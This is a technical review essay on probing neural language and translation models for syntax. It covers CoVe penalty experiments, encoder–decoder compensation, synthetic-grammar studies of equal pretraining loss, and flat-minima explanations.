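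### Why equal cosines need not lower the probing score

The experiment used the structural probe, which works on the differences between word vectors. Adding the same vector to every word vector leaves those differences unchanged but brings the cosines closer together. Suppose three words have the vectors A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (−1, 0, 0). Adding (0, 0, 3) to all three changes the cosine between A and B from 0 to 0.9 and the cosine between A and C from −1 to 0.8, while the squared distances stay at 2 and 4. A larger shared vector would bring the cosines closer still. The translation loss does not have to rise, because bias terms in the decoder can cancel a constant shift.

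An encoder could also hold the tree in some directions and use the remaining ones to even out the cosines. Hewitt and Manning found that giving their probe more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain on ELMo or BERT, whose vectors have 768 or 1,024. If CoVe is similar, an encoder of size 600 has plenty of dimensions for both.

So training could have minimised the penalty in several ways without lowering the UUAS. The UUAS did drop, so training did something more damaging, but we can't identify what from the formula alone. Measuring w, the cosines and the lengths of the vectors after training would narrow down the possibilities.

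### How far the score fell

The structural probe recovered 72.6% of tree edges (the UUAS score) from the ordinary, unpruned CoVe. In the chart of results for the penalised models, the axes run from about 64 to 72 in UUAS and from about 2.0 to 3.0 in cross-entropy. The axis limits are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the largest drop in UUAS was around eight or nine points.

A score of 64 is still above both the linear chain (48.9) and the untrained recurrent layer (59.8) in Hewitt and Manning's tests. But CoVe's training adds only about 13 points over the untrained layer, and a fall to 64 would remove roughly two thirds of that gain. The comparison is rough because those baselines come from a different corpus and a different model. An untrained CoVe encoder, scored on the same text as the trained one, would be a much better baseline.

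"Mediocre" therefore seems a fair description. The penalised models scored above an untrained network and probably kept some of the structure that training adds. They are not examples of good translation with almost no structure that probes can find.

"Near-to-best" is harder to interpret because the paper sets no threshold. If the cross-entropies are in nats, a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 increases perplexity from 7.4 to 8.2, and a rise to 2.5 increases it to 12.2. Losing most of the benefit of training would be a striking result at a cross-entropy of 2.1, but much less surprising at 2.5.

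The best loss in this experiment also came from a small recurrent model trained on a modest collection of talks. A stronger translation model would very likely reach a lower loss, and it might need grammatical information that CoVe did not need.

### Penalised and pruned models at the same loss

Pruning also lowered the UUAS as the loss rose, but Nikoulina and colleagues write that the score fell "significantly faster" with the penalty. They do not give slopes for the two curves or a test of the difference. Their claim fits their finding that, among the best pruned models, the structural probe's score had no statistically significant relation to the loss. They suggest that a network could reach a state with less linguistic information "given the same pretraining loss".

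The penalised models have "the same pretraining loss" as pruned models, not as the ordinary CoVe. Their cross-entropy rose as their probing scores fell, so translation got somewhat worse. The experiment shows that lowering the scores with the penalty worsened translation less than lowering them by pruning.

Pruned and penalised models may also translate worse for different reasons. A pruned network probably does so because it has fewer weights. A penalised network keeps all its weights and may translate worse only because the penalty pulls its vectors away from where translation alone would put them. A better comparison for the penalised model would be an unpruned CoVe whose training stopped early at the same loss. Even so, the result is some evidence that loss does not determine the probing score, which is the weaker of the two challenges to the rediscovery hypothesis.

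Nikoulina's team add that ordinary training does not naturally take this path, and that such states are therefore "probably more difficult to reach". The first claim agrees with their pruning results, but the second doesn't follow from it. Ordinary training may miss these states simply because they don't lower its loss, and adding one term to the loss was enough to reach them. How common they are among all the networks that translate well is a separate question, which can't be answered from a single series of models.

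### Limits of the design

The structural probe is a risky choice as the only measure, because the penalty acts on the same geometry that the probe reads. For vectors of length 1,

‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² = 2(1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ))

so if all vectors have the same length, equal cosines mean equal distances. The probe can still stretch some directions and shrink others, but it has to recover the tree from vectors that training has pushed towards equal spacing. An edge probe for parts of speech, by contrast, reads each word's vector separately, and the penalty puts no direct limit on what a single vector contains. The information may have stayed in the encoder in a form that the structural probe handles badly. Edge probes and description length would help to distinguish a rearrangement of the information from a real loss.

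The penalty also treats a verb and its object the same as any two words that stand close together, so it is not aimed at syntax. In Hewitt and Manning's newspaper text, nearly half of all tree edges join adjacent words, so a network that stops distinguishing near words from more distant ones will score lower on UUAS even if nothing specific to grammar has changed. A possible control would penalise word pairs chosen without regard to their distance in the sentence, with α set so that the translation loss rises by the same amount. If UUAS fell just as far, the drop would reflect general damage to the vectors.

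This result may be especially easy to get in translation. The model sees the whole English sentence, and many German words follow almost directly from a single English one, as "Katze" does from "cat". Grammar still matters, for example because German puts the verb at the end of many subordinate clauses, but a good part of the loss depends on vocabulary. A next-token model has no source sentence, so the same damage to its vectors might raise its loss more.

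*How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (2022) changed BERT's whole training task instead of adding a penalty. It compared models trained on two linguistically motivated tasks, one of them the usual prediction of hidden words, with models trained on three tasks without that motivation. Probes for linguistic properties found only small differences between the models. An unusual training task therefore doesn't necessarily lower probing scores by much, which makes it more likely that CoVe's scores fell because the penalty acted directly on its vectors. But losses on different tasks are not comparable, so the BERT models can't show whether a probing score can fall while the loss stays the same.

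Nikoulina's team say that CoVe's fixed GloVe vectors, or a decoder that makes up for a damaged encoder, could explain their result, and that drawing any conclusion might take more extensive adversarial experiments. There appears to be no published replication or direct follow-up. Tezekbayev's thesis restates the pruning results for CoVe and the mathematical argument but omits this experiment.

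## Two rival explanations: fixed word vectors and a loss measured in the decoder

Nikoulina and colleagues suspect two features of CoVe, either of which could have kept the loss low while the probing score fell. The fixed GloVe vectors always gave the model a good representation of each English word, and the decoder may have compensated for a disturbed encoder. If either feature produced the result, the experiment is evidence about the design of translation models and much weaker evidence about whether good prediction requires grammar.

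Nikoulina's team tested neither explanation. Studies of other translation models make the decoder a plausible cause of at least part of the effect. The GloVe vectors are a less plausible cause, because one of their two roles works against the observed result.

### From an English word to the loss

McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Learned in Translation*, introduced CoVe. Its encoder turns the GloVe vectors x₁ … xₙ of an English sentence, with 300 numbers each, into contextual vectors h₁ … hₙ with 600 numbers each. The decoder keeps a state s, which summarises the German words so far. To predict the next German word, it computes

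αᵢ = softmaxᵢ(hᵢ · (W₁s + b₁))

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

u = tanh(W₂[c; s] + b₂)

q = softmax(W_out u)

Here αᵢ is the attention weight on English word i, c is the weighted average of the encoder's vectors, [c; s] is c and s joined end to end, and q gives the probability of each German word.

These four lines don't include the GloVe vectors. The decoder gets all its information about the English sentence through the encoder's vectors h. McCann's team joined GloVe to the encoder's output only after translation training, when they reused the encoder for other tasks, and Nikoulina's team did the same for probing. The probe's input is therefore [xᵢ; hᵢ], while the decoder receives only hᵢ and the penalty applies only to hᵢ.

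### Fixed vectors as the encoder's input

The fixed word vectors that the encoder takes as input could help keep the loss low, because the penalty can't change them. If training updated these vectors, the penalty might blur differences between words that the translation depends on.

Good word vectors matter for translation. In *Echo State Neural Machine Translation*, Garg, Cao and Ge (2020) began with an English–French model in which they trained only the output layer and left all other weights random and frozen. It scored 4.44 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Training the word vectors as well raised the score to 26.63, and training all the weights raised it to 39.15.

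Freezing good word vectors matters much less. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification*, trained Finnish–English models without an encoder, so that the decoder attended directly to word vectors with a position code added. A model that learned its word vectors from scratch scored 15.9 BLEU. Models that started with vectors copied from a complete translation model scored 16.1 when the vectors were frozen and 16.2 when they could keep changing. None of these models had a penalty, so these results can't show how much freezing the vectors protected CoVe.

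That protection is incomplete because the encoder still has to pass on each word's identity in the same vectors that the penalty distorts. The pruned CoVe models had the same fixed GloVe layer, so that layer is unlikely to explain why the score fell faster with the penalty than with pruning.

### Fixed vectors in the probe's input

The GloVe vectors in the probe's input have the opposite effect, because they hold the score up. The structural probe's matrix B has one block of columns for each half of the joined vector, so the predicted distance is

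d(i, j) = ‖Bₓ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + B_h(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

If the encoder's half became useless, training could set B_h to zero, and the probe would still do about as well as it does on GloVe alone. The static GloVe vectors can therefore hide part of a decline in the encoder's half, but they can't cause the probe's score to drop.

How high the floor is depends on the task. Tenney and colleagues ran their edge probes on GloVe alone and on the full CoVe vectors, with these F1 scores:

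| Task | GloVe alone | GloVe and encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Parts of speech | 85.7 | 94.0 |
| Dependency labels | 75.0 | 83.6 |
| Coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) | 72.9 | 79.2 |
| Semantic roles | 59.7 | 80.4 |
| Constituents | 56.1 | 81.6 |

These figures support the explanation that Nikoulina's team gave for the flat part-of-speech and entity scores of their pruned CoVe models. Even if pruning had made the encoder useless, the scores could have dropped by only about 2 points for entities and about 8 for parts of speech, compared with about 25 for constituents. The gains may differ between the two studies because Tenney's CoVe was trained on 7 million sentence pairs and Nikoulina's on about 210,000, but both used the same GloVe vectors.

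An encoder trained on so little text may add even less. McCann's team trained one on the same kind of data, transcribed TED talks, and tested whether its vectors helped a classifier decide if one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 87.5% with the encoder's vectors joined to GloVe's and 87.7% with GloVe alone. However, the classifier had its own recurrent network, which could supply much of the context that GloVe lacks.

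A probe can recover little of a parse tree from fixed word vectors. Hewitt and Manning did not test GloVe, but the static layer of ELMo reached a UUAS of only 26.8. The penalised CoVe models seem to have stayed above 60, so GloVe alone can't account for their scores. Most of what the probe used must have come from the encoder, perhaps in combination with GloVe. In this respect the structural probe suited the experiment better than a part-of-speech probe, whose score could hardly have fallen whatever the penalty did.

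Some later work removes static information before probing. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained syntactic probes on 32 open models. They first subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from its vector at every later layer ℓ:

hᵢ(ℓ) − hᵢ(0)

In GPT-2 and many similar models, each layer adds its output to a running sum that starts with the word's own vector, so subtracting that vector leaves only what the layers have added. Those additions can still depend on the word, so the method reduces lexical information but does not eliminate it.

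Agarwal's team also trained a control probe to recover the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, using only pairs with the same part-of-speech tag. The control depends on how well a model's vectors carry word information and should not depend on syntax. Adding it to the CoVe experiment could show whether the penalty had damaged syntax in particular or the vectors in general. Subtracting CoVe's static vectors from its contextual ones wouldn't work, because they have different numbers of dimensions, but an experimenter can leave out the GloVe part.

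### How a decoder can absorb a change in the encoder

Suppose the encoder's vectors are all multiplied by the same invertible matrix M, so that hᵢ becomes Mhᵢ. The decoder can cancel this change exactly if W₁ and b₁ are multiplied by the inverse transpose of M, and the part of W₂ that acts on c is multiplied by the inverse of M. The attention weights, the predicted probabilities and the loss then stay the same, even though the angles between the encoder's vectors may be completely different. A penalty on those angles can therefore change the encoder a great deal without making translation worse.

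This kind of compensation can't explain the lower UUAS, though, because the structural probe is also linear, and multiplying B_h by the inverse of M restores the old distances. The best achievable score falls only if the encoder changes in a way that no linear map can undo. If the loss stays low even then, either translation requires less of the encoder's syntactic structure than the probe does, or the decoder reconstructs the missing structure itself.

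The decoder has some means of doing so. During training it receives the correct German words before the one it is predicting, and these determine much of that word's grammar. After "Die Katze", for example, a singular verb is likely whatever the encoder provides. The decoder can also attend to a different mixture of English words at each step, so it can combine information that the encoder left separate.

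### Translation with random, fixed or missing encoders

Researchers have tested how well a decoder copes with a poor encoder, usually to make translation models smaller or simpler. Garg and colleagues replaced the encoder's recurrent layers with random ones of the form

hₜ = tanh(ρW_res hₜ₋₁ + γW_in xₜ)

where xₜ is the layer's input at word t. The matrices W_res and W_in stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the two scaling factors ρ and γ in each layer. Such a network mixes every new word into a fading memory of the earlier ones. It learns no grammar, but its state still depends on the words and their order, and a trained decoder can learn to read it.

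*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) restricts a Transformer encoder instead. Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, which normally learn which other words to draw on. The study replaced them with fixed rules based only on position, such as "take the previous word" or "take the next word". The encoder's representation of a verb can therefore draw only on words at the prescribed positions, whether or not the verb's subject is among them.

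The encoder-free models of Tang and colleagues go furthest, because the vector for each source word depends only on the word and its position.

| Change to the encoder | Languages | BLEU with the ordinary encoder | BLEU after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recurrent layers (Garg and colleagues) | English–French | 39.15 | 35.21 |
| All eight attention heads fixed (Raganato and colleagues) | English–German | 25.02 | 24.64 |
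| No encoder, Transformer decoder (Tang and colleagues) | Finnish–English | 18.9 | 15.9 |
| No encoder, recurrent decoder (Tang and colleagues) | Finnish–English | 15.9 | 12.5 |

Garg's random encoder is the closest parallel to the penalised CoVe. The model kept 90% of its BLEU score although training had taught its encoder almost nothing. Random recurrent vectors also get middling probing scores, as the untrained layer in Hewitt and Manning's tests did. In Tenney's tests, an ELMo with random context layers achieved less than 30% of the full model's improvement over static vectors. So a translator with a random encoder would probably have a mediocre probing score and translate tolerably, the same combination that Nikoulina's team found. However, no study has measured both on a translator with a random encoder, and Garg's word vectors, unlike CoVe's, could adapt to the random layers above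 them.

Random encoders also do surprisingly well outside translation. In *No Training Required* (2019), the best random sentence encoder averaged within 1.7 points of InferSent, a trained encoder, on a set of transfer tasks.

Raganato's small drop in BLEU is weaker evidence for recovery by the decoder than it appears, because only the attention patterns were fixed. The encoder's other weights still learned, and over six layers they could combine neighbouring words into something like phrases, so the vectors may have held plenty of syntax.

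Comparing decoders is more informative. Raganato and colleagues trained models with seven fixed heads and one learned head per encoder layer, then switched off the learned head. This lowered German–English BLEU by 4.05 points with a one-layer decoder but only 0.78 with a six-layer decoder. They infer that a stronger decoder can compensate for missing encoder representations. The model with the six-layer decoder may also have relied less on that head from the start, but its decoder would still have been computing something the encoder could have computed.

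Their tests of grammar in the output fit this account. Switching off the learned head made no detectable difference to the model's preference for correct subject–verb agreement in German when the decoder had six layers. With a one-layer decoder, accuracy clearly fell, roughly in line with the overall drop in translation quality.

But the compensation has limits. Switching off the "previous word" head lowered the German–English score by 3.26 points even with six decoder layers. Garg's team found that a random encoder lowered the score by 3.94 points, compared with 1.17 for a random decoder. *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) found that training only the embedding layer of a Transformer, with the other components random and frozen, was not enough for translation, so some other part has to learn to combine words.

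### The cost of a missing encoder in pretraining loss

BLEU scores depend on the finished translations and only indirectly on the pretraining loss, but Tang's team also report perplexity, which allows a direct comparison. Removing the encoder raised the Transformer's perplexity from 9.6 to 11.7, an increase of 0.20 nats in cross-entropy. It raised the recurrent model's perplexity from 14.9 to 25.2, or 0.53 nats.

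CoVe is a recurrent model, so the larger figure is the better guide. Its decoder also computes only one weighted average of the English words per step, whereas a six-layer Transformer decoder attends to the source six times and can use the result from one layer to direct its attention in the next. If losing all context in the encoder hurt CoVe by the same amount, the increase in loss would equal about half the range in Nikoulina's chart. The decoder can thus reduce the damage, but a recurrent one probably can't fully compensate for an encoder that has lost all its contextual structure.

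The same figures show that the loss can be a poor indicator of what an encoder represents. Tang's encoder-free Transformer had a lower perplexity than the recurrent model with a full encoder, 11.7 against 14.9, on the same data. Because the Transformer has no encoder, its source vectors contain no information about neighbouring words, and a structural probe could use only word identity and position. The Transformer would therefore almost certainly have a lower probing score on the source side than the recurrent model, despite its better loss.

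This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a low translation loss guarantees readable syntax in the encoder. It is much weaker evidence against the rediscovery hypothesis, because the structure may have moved to the decoder. In every layer, the encoder-free Transformer spread its attention more widely over the source words than the ordinary model did. Tang's team interpret this as the decoder compensating by gathering the context that the source vectors lack. The study did not probe the decoder's own vectors, so it is unknown whether they contain more syntax as a result.

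The encoder-free Transformer's loss was also not quite near-best. Adding one encoder layer lowered perplexity from 11.7 to 10.3, and six layers lowered it to 9.6, so context in the encoder helped even a strong decoder.

### Why pruning is an uneven comparison

Measuring the loss in the decoder also affects the comparison between penalised and pruned models. Pruning removed weights from both CoVe's encoder and its decoder, whereas the penalty acted only on the encoder.

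A weaker decoder raises the translation loss but has little direct effect on the encoder's vectors, which are the probe's input. For example, pruning and the penalty might each damage the encoder enough to lower the UUAS by 4 points and raise the loss by 0.2 nats. If pruning also weakens the decoder and adds another 0.2 nats, the pruned model loses 10 UUAS points per nat and the penalised model loses 20, even though their encoders are equally damaged.

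These numbers are invented, and training lets the two halves adapt to each other, so the real effect could be smaller. But it is in the direction that Nikoulina's team observed, and it does not depend on the decoder repairing anything. Pruning only the encoder would have given a fairer comparison.

### The probed layer in models with a single stack

A similar problem arises in BERT and GPT, although they have no separate decoder. Their output head takes only the top layer's vector as input, so the loss constrains that vector directly and lower layers only through the computations above them. When an experimenter probes layer 8 of a 12-layer model, the last four layers process the probed vectors before the loss is computed, much as CoVe's decoder processes its encoder's vectors.

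The top vector only has to yield the right probabilities for the missing or next token. Syntax that helped compute those probabilities in the middle of the network may no longer be easy to read at the top. According to the review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), syntactic probing has mainly been used to find where in the network syntax is easiest to read.

Tenney's results for BERT-large show how much the choice of layer matters. A probe that read the top layer joined to the static vectors scored 80.1 on constituents, while one that read a learned mixture of all layers scored 87.0. Both probes read the same model, so the loss was the same. Tenney's team attribute the difference to intermediate layers, which hold more of the relevant information. The gap of about seven points is not much smaller than the largest drop that Nikoulina's penalty seems to have caused, though the two are on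 different scales.

The decline towards the top layers can be much steeper. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) tested whether a classifier could identify a Greek sentence's type from a model's vectors after a relative clause. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones. The paper describes the late layers as recoding syntax, so a classifier's failure there does not necessarily mean that the model has discarded the information.

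Some probing methods hide such a decline. In *Derivational Probing* (2025), BERT's UUAS levelled off around the middle layers, whereas in earlier studies it later fell. The paper attributes this difference to its probe's input, a weighted average of all layers from 0 up to the one under test. Earlier layers in such an average can keep a later layer's score high, much as GloVe does in CoVe's joined vectors.

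Agarwal and colleagues excluded the layer-0 vectors from their tests and found that most models had their best layer in the first half of the network. T5 3B, an encoder–decoder model, scored low in most layers but above 0.7 in its best one. A low score at one layer is therefore not evidence that a network lacks syntax unless the other layers also score low.

Models like T5 also allow a direct comparison of encoder and decoder. T5 and BART both learn by restoring damaged text, with the loss computed at the decoder's output. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes work by Koto and colleagues, who probed both models for discourse structure (the relations between parts of a document) and found that encoder layers did better than decoder layers. In ordinary training, probes can evidently read this kind of structure better from the encoder, even though the loss is measured in the decoder.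 However, discourse structure is not syntax, and these models had no penalty that might have pushed structure out of the encoder.

### Separating the two explanations

The test that takes the least compute needs no new translation training. An experimenter would train the structural probe three times on each penalised CoVe model, using GloVe alone, the encoder's vectors alone, and the two joined. The results would show how much GloVe had kept the score from falling and how much the score for the encoder's own vectors had dropped.

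To find out what kept the loss low, the experimenter would have to repeat the penalised training with one change at a time. One version would start the English word vectors from GloVe but let them change during training. If keeping these vectors fixed had held the loss down, the loss should rise more in this version for the same drop in UUAS on the encoder's vectors.

Another version would keep GloVe fixed and use a frozen decoder from an ordinary CoVe. A single trainable linear map should connect the encoder to the decoder. Without it, the loss could rise just because the encoder had changed its coordinates, which doesn't affect a linear probe. If the loss rose much faster than in the original experiment, the decoder's ability to adapt would explain at least part of the result. If neither change made a difference, translation probably doesn't depend much on the structure that the probe measures.

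A frozen decoder might still do well because it already has enough German grammar of its own. Probing the decoder's states on parsed German text would help test this. If the decoder's score rose as the encoder's fell, that would suggest that syntax had moved from the encoder to the decoder.

The most direct test would apply the penalty to a small masked language model, such as the six-layer RoBERTa from the pruning experiments, instead of a translation model. Its word vectors are trainable, the probe's input contains no added GloVe vectors, and the output head takes the top layer as input directly. The penalty would have to cover every layer, because otherwise the model could still encode syntax in the exempt layers.

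## Synthetic grammars where the best possible loss is known

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with masked models in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained BERT-like Transformers on sentences from a randomly generated grammar. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which nobody can do for English. Their probes read the same vectors as the output head, so no decoder could make up for damage to the representations, as CoVe's decoder may have done.

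### How a grammar fixes the loss floor

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) generates a sentence by repeatedly replacing symbols according to rules, each with a fixed probability. In a small grammar of English, "sentence" might become "noun phrase" followed by "verb phrase", which are replaced in turn until only words remain. The intermediate symbols are called non-terminals, and together they form the sentence's parse tree.

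Liu and colleagues used a grammar with 200 words and 50 non-terminals, in which every rule replaces one symbol with two. The rules are random, so the non-terminals have no meaning, but each one groups words as "noun phrase" does in an English parse. A probe that predicts the non-terminal above a stretch of words is therefore labelling a constituent. The correct labels come from the grammar and don't depend on any linguist's theory of syntax.

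Anyone who has the rules can calculate the probability of a whole sentence by summing over all the trees that could produce it. The inside algorithm does this efficiently by working upwards from short spans to long ones. The true probability of a masked word then follows from

Pr(xₜ = c | the other words) = Pr(sentence with c at t) / Σ_c′ Pr(sentence with c′ at t)

Suppose a grammar gives "The old dog chased a cat" a probability of 0.0003 and "The old dog chased a ball" 0.0001, and allows no other last word. If the last word is masked, the true probabilities are 3/4 for "cat" and 1/4 for "ball", with an entropy of 0.56 nats. Averaging such entropies over positions and sentences gives the lowest possible loss for the whole language, which is 3.196 for this grammar, presumably in nats. Guessing uniformly among the 200 words would give a loss of 5.298 nats.

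In the three probing tasks, a probe predicts the non-terminal above a span of 32 words (task A), 16 words (task B) or 8 words (task C). The correct label is the most probable non-terminal given the words, so a perfect predictor could score 100%. With 50 possible labels, uniform guessing would score 2%. A realistic baseline may be much higher, because some labels could be far more common than others. The paper doesn't report the score for always choosing the most common label, or a probe's score on an untrained network.

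### Three near-perfect predictors with different scores

Liu and colleagues compared two Transformers of 235 million weights with a "look-up table" of the true probabilities:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Excess loss | Task A (%) | Task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 0.008 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 0.010 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 0 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

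The first Transformer learned only to predict masked words, using AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. For the second, training minimised

L_pretraining − λ · L_probe

where λ sets the strength of the adversarial term. The procedure draws two separate sets of labelled sentences, fits a linear probe on the first, and then changes the network so that this probe does badly on the second. Because the probe is refitted as the network changes, simply rotating the vectors doesn't help. This is a more direct attack on structure than CoVe's penalty.

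The researchers built the look-up table without training a network. For each position in a sentence, they calculated the true probabilities of all 200 words given the rest of the sentence, and used those 200 numbers as the position's vector. An output head that copied these numbers unchanged would give the true probabilities, so its loss would equal the best possible loss by definition. The probe's input is the vectors for all positions joined end to end, or 6,400 numbers for a 32-word sentence.

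The two Transformers show that one model can have a lower probing score than another at nearly the same loss. Both achieve more than 99% of the possible improvement over uniform guessing, and their losses differ by only 0.002, but adversarial training lowered the probing score by about seven points on each task. On task B, the adversarially trained model scored below an ordinary model with 9 million weights. The standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.5 points come from refitting the probe, not from repeating the pretraining. This is still much better evidence than the CoVe experiment, in which the distance from the best possible loss was unknown.

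However, it is not an example of near-best loss with almost no structure. Naming the right non-terminal out of 50 in 83% of sentences requires a good deal of information about the tree, unless one label is extremely common. The paper doesn't report a series of models with increasing λ, so we can't tell how much further the score could have fallen or how much that would have raised the loss.

The look-up table has the best possible loss and the lowest probe scores, but its vectors still contain information about the tree. If a non-terminal makes certain words likely at several positions, the probabilities at those positions are evidence of that non-terminal. Any network with the best possible loss must output the same probabilities. A probe that first applied the network's own output head, with each word masked in turn, could therefore score at least as well as the look-up table did. Perfect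 prediction in this grammar therefore guarantees a fair amount of recoverable structure.

It is also unclear whether training could produce such a network. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough Transformer could implement the table, because Transformers can approximate any such function, but they did not build one. Its lower layers would still have to calculate the right probabilities. They might do this by representing the tree, in which case a probe on those layers would find it. The output head of a standard Transformer also works with log-probabilities, which a softmax turns into probabilities. A linear probe might score higher or lower on the logarithms than on the probabilities in the table.

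The Transformer trained in the ordinary way scored 19 points higher than the table on task A and 10 points higher on task B, so its vectors made more structure linearly readable than its predictions alone would. This result qualifies a bound by Saunshi and colleagues that ties performance on later tasks to how well a model predicts.

### Model size and training after convergence

Scores also varied at nearly equal loss without any adversary. Once the Transformers were large enough to come close to the best possible loss, a further increase in size raised the task B score by 6.9 points but barely changed the loss. Liu and colleagues found that compressing the probe's input to 512 numbers with a random projection made no difference to the results, so the gain doesn't seem to come from larger models giving the probe more numbers.

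The same effect appeared in two other artificial languages. One came from a hidden Markov model, which moves through a chain of hidden states and produces one word from each. The best possible loss was 3.758, and larger recurrent networks were 4.5 points better at identifying the tenth hidden state. The other was text generated by OPT, an openly released language model, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The best possible loss there was 1.865, and larger models gained 2.0 points on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question.

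Longer training had a similar effect. After the loss had levelled off, accuracy rose by another 1.6 points on the grammar and 4.0 on the hidden Markov model. In Nikoulina's RoBERTa, by contrast, the loss kept improving long after the syntactic scores had peaked. Loss can therefore change while probe scores barely change, and vice versa.

### Flat minima as an explanation

If many settings of the weights give the same loss, something else must determine which one training reaches. Liu and colleagues propose that it is flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They measure it by the trace of the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. If every weight receives independent random noise with variance s², the average rise in loss at a minimum is approximately

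ΔL ≈ ½ s² Tr(H)

The trace was 8.01 for the ordinary 235-million-weight Transformer and 19.34 for the adversarial one. The same small noise would therefore raise the adversarial model's loss 2.4 times as much as the ordinary model's. On task C, the ordinary model, which is flatter, scored 55.7% and the adversarial model scored 50.2%.

Their theory of why training finds flat minima starts from the randomness of text. Even a perfect model can't know which word was masked, so individual training examples keep pushing the weights around after the average loss has reached its floor. At the floor, the covariance of these random pushes equals the Hessian, which means that they are largest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. The weights therefore jitter around the set of perfect solutions and, on average, drift along it according to

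dθ/dt = −¼ ∇Tr(H)

where the gradient is taken only along directions that keep the loss at its floor. This drift reduces the trace, much as ordinary training reduces the loss.

The theorem applies to plain stochastic gradient descent with a vanishingly small learning rate. It also assumes that training starts from a perfect solution and that the perfect solutions form a smooth surface. The models in the table were trained with AdamW, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Liu and colleagues did use plain gradient descent to study training after convergence, and in those runs the trace fell as the probing score rose, as the theory predicts.

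Flatness could also explain the effect of size. Duplicating a small network's weights in the right way produces a larger network that makes the same predictions, so the larger architecture has every solution the smaller one has and may have flatter ones. In one series of models with nearly equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

This evidence is all correlational. Adversarial training, size and training time each changed both the trace and the score, and no experiment changed flatness alone. The trace also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) cites an argument by Dinh and colleagues that flatness can change arbitrarily without changing what a network computes. For example, doubling the weights into a simple neuron and halving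 the weights out of it changes the trace but not the predictions or the information available to a probe.

Later tests give flatness mixed support. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 224 fine-tuned versions of two 8-billion-parameter models. Within a given model, task and tuning method, loss reliably predicted task performance, and adding an estimate of the trace did not reliably improve the prediction. Across eight checkpoints from two optimisers, however, flatter models were better at following general instructions. The rank correlation with instruction-following score was −0.71 for the trace and −0.36 for loss.

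Sagawa and Kojima (2026) found in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* that the trace did not reliably predict performance in models trained on written formulas of molecules. On 26 of their 36 tasks, linear probes tended to get worse as training continued and the pretraining loss fell. The tasks concern chemical properties, but the results show that a model can get better at prediction while its vectors become harder for linear probes to read, even without an adversary.

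Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on real text with an optimiser that favours weights close to a minimum for every data source. Performance on later tasks improved at nearly the same pretraining loss. They attribute the improvement to this closeness rather than to flatness.

### A bracket language with six tokens

Liu and colleagues also prove, for a very simple language, that the flattest perfect solution transfers. A sentence in this language is any string with equal numbers of left and right brackets, in any order, and the model has to fill in one masked bracket. The shortest sentences the theorem covers have six brackets, and there are 20 of them.

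If the fourth bracket in "( ) ( ( ) )" is masked, two left and three right brackets remain, so the missing one must be a left bracket. The visible brackets always determine the masked one, so the best possible loss is zero.

One solution is to count the visible brackets. Let s be the number of left brackets minus the number of right brackets, which is −1 here. One neuron computes max(0, s) and a second computes max(0, −s). The output is the second value minus the first, which is 1 here and means "left". When s is 1, the output is −1, which means "right".

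The other solution uses many neurons with random weights. Each responds to an arbitrary combination of brackets and positions, and none counts anything. With enough neurons, training only the output weights can make the predictions as accurate as required for every masked sentence. The number of neurons used in the proof grows roughly as 2 to the power of the sentence length.

The transfer task is to compute the difference between the numbers of left and right brackets in arbitrary strings of six brackets, with nothing masked. The neurons stay frozen and only the output weights are refitted, as with a linear probe. For "( ( ( (", the counting neurons output 4 and 0. Two labelled strings, one with more left brackets than right and one with more right than left, are enough to determine both output weights, and the model is then correct on all 64 possible strings. With random neurons, two examples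 leave most of the output weights undetermined.

The counting solution is flatter because only one of its neurons is active at a time. Random neurons partly cancel each other out, so an output of 1 might be the difference between 50 and 49. Changing either number by 1% then shifts the output by about 0.5, compared with 0.01 for a 1% change in the counting solution.

The random solution also contains structure. The difference between the counts is a linear function of the brackets, and with enough random neurons, some weighted sum of the neurons equals that difference on every string. A linear probe with plenty of labelled strings could therefore recover the difference from either solution. The solutions differ in how many examples the probe needs, which Voita and Titov's description length measures and accuracy on a large dataset can miss.

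Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that, for languages of properly nested brackets, a two-layer Transformer can predict optimally even if its second layer spreads attention evenly over all brackets. Ordinary training also produced many different attention patterns in models with at least 97% accuracy. But the proof assumes that the first layer's vectors encode each bracket's type and nesting depth, so a probe could read this structure from those vectors whatever the attention pattern.

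### Ordinary training on richer grammars

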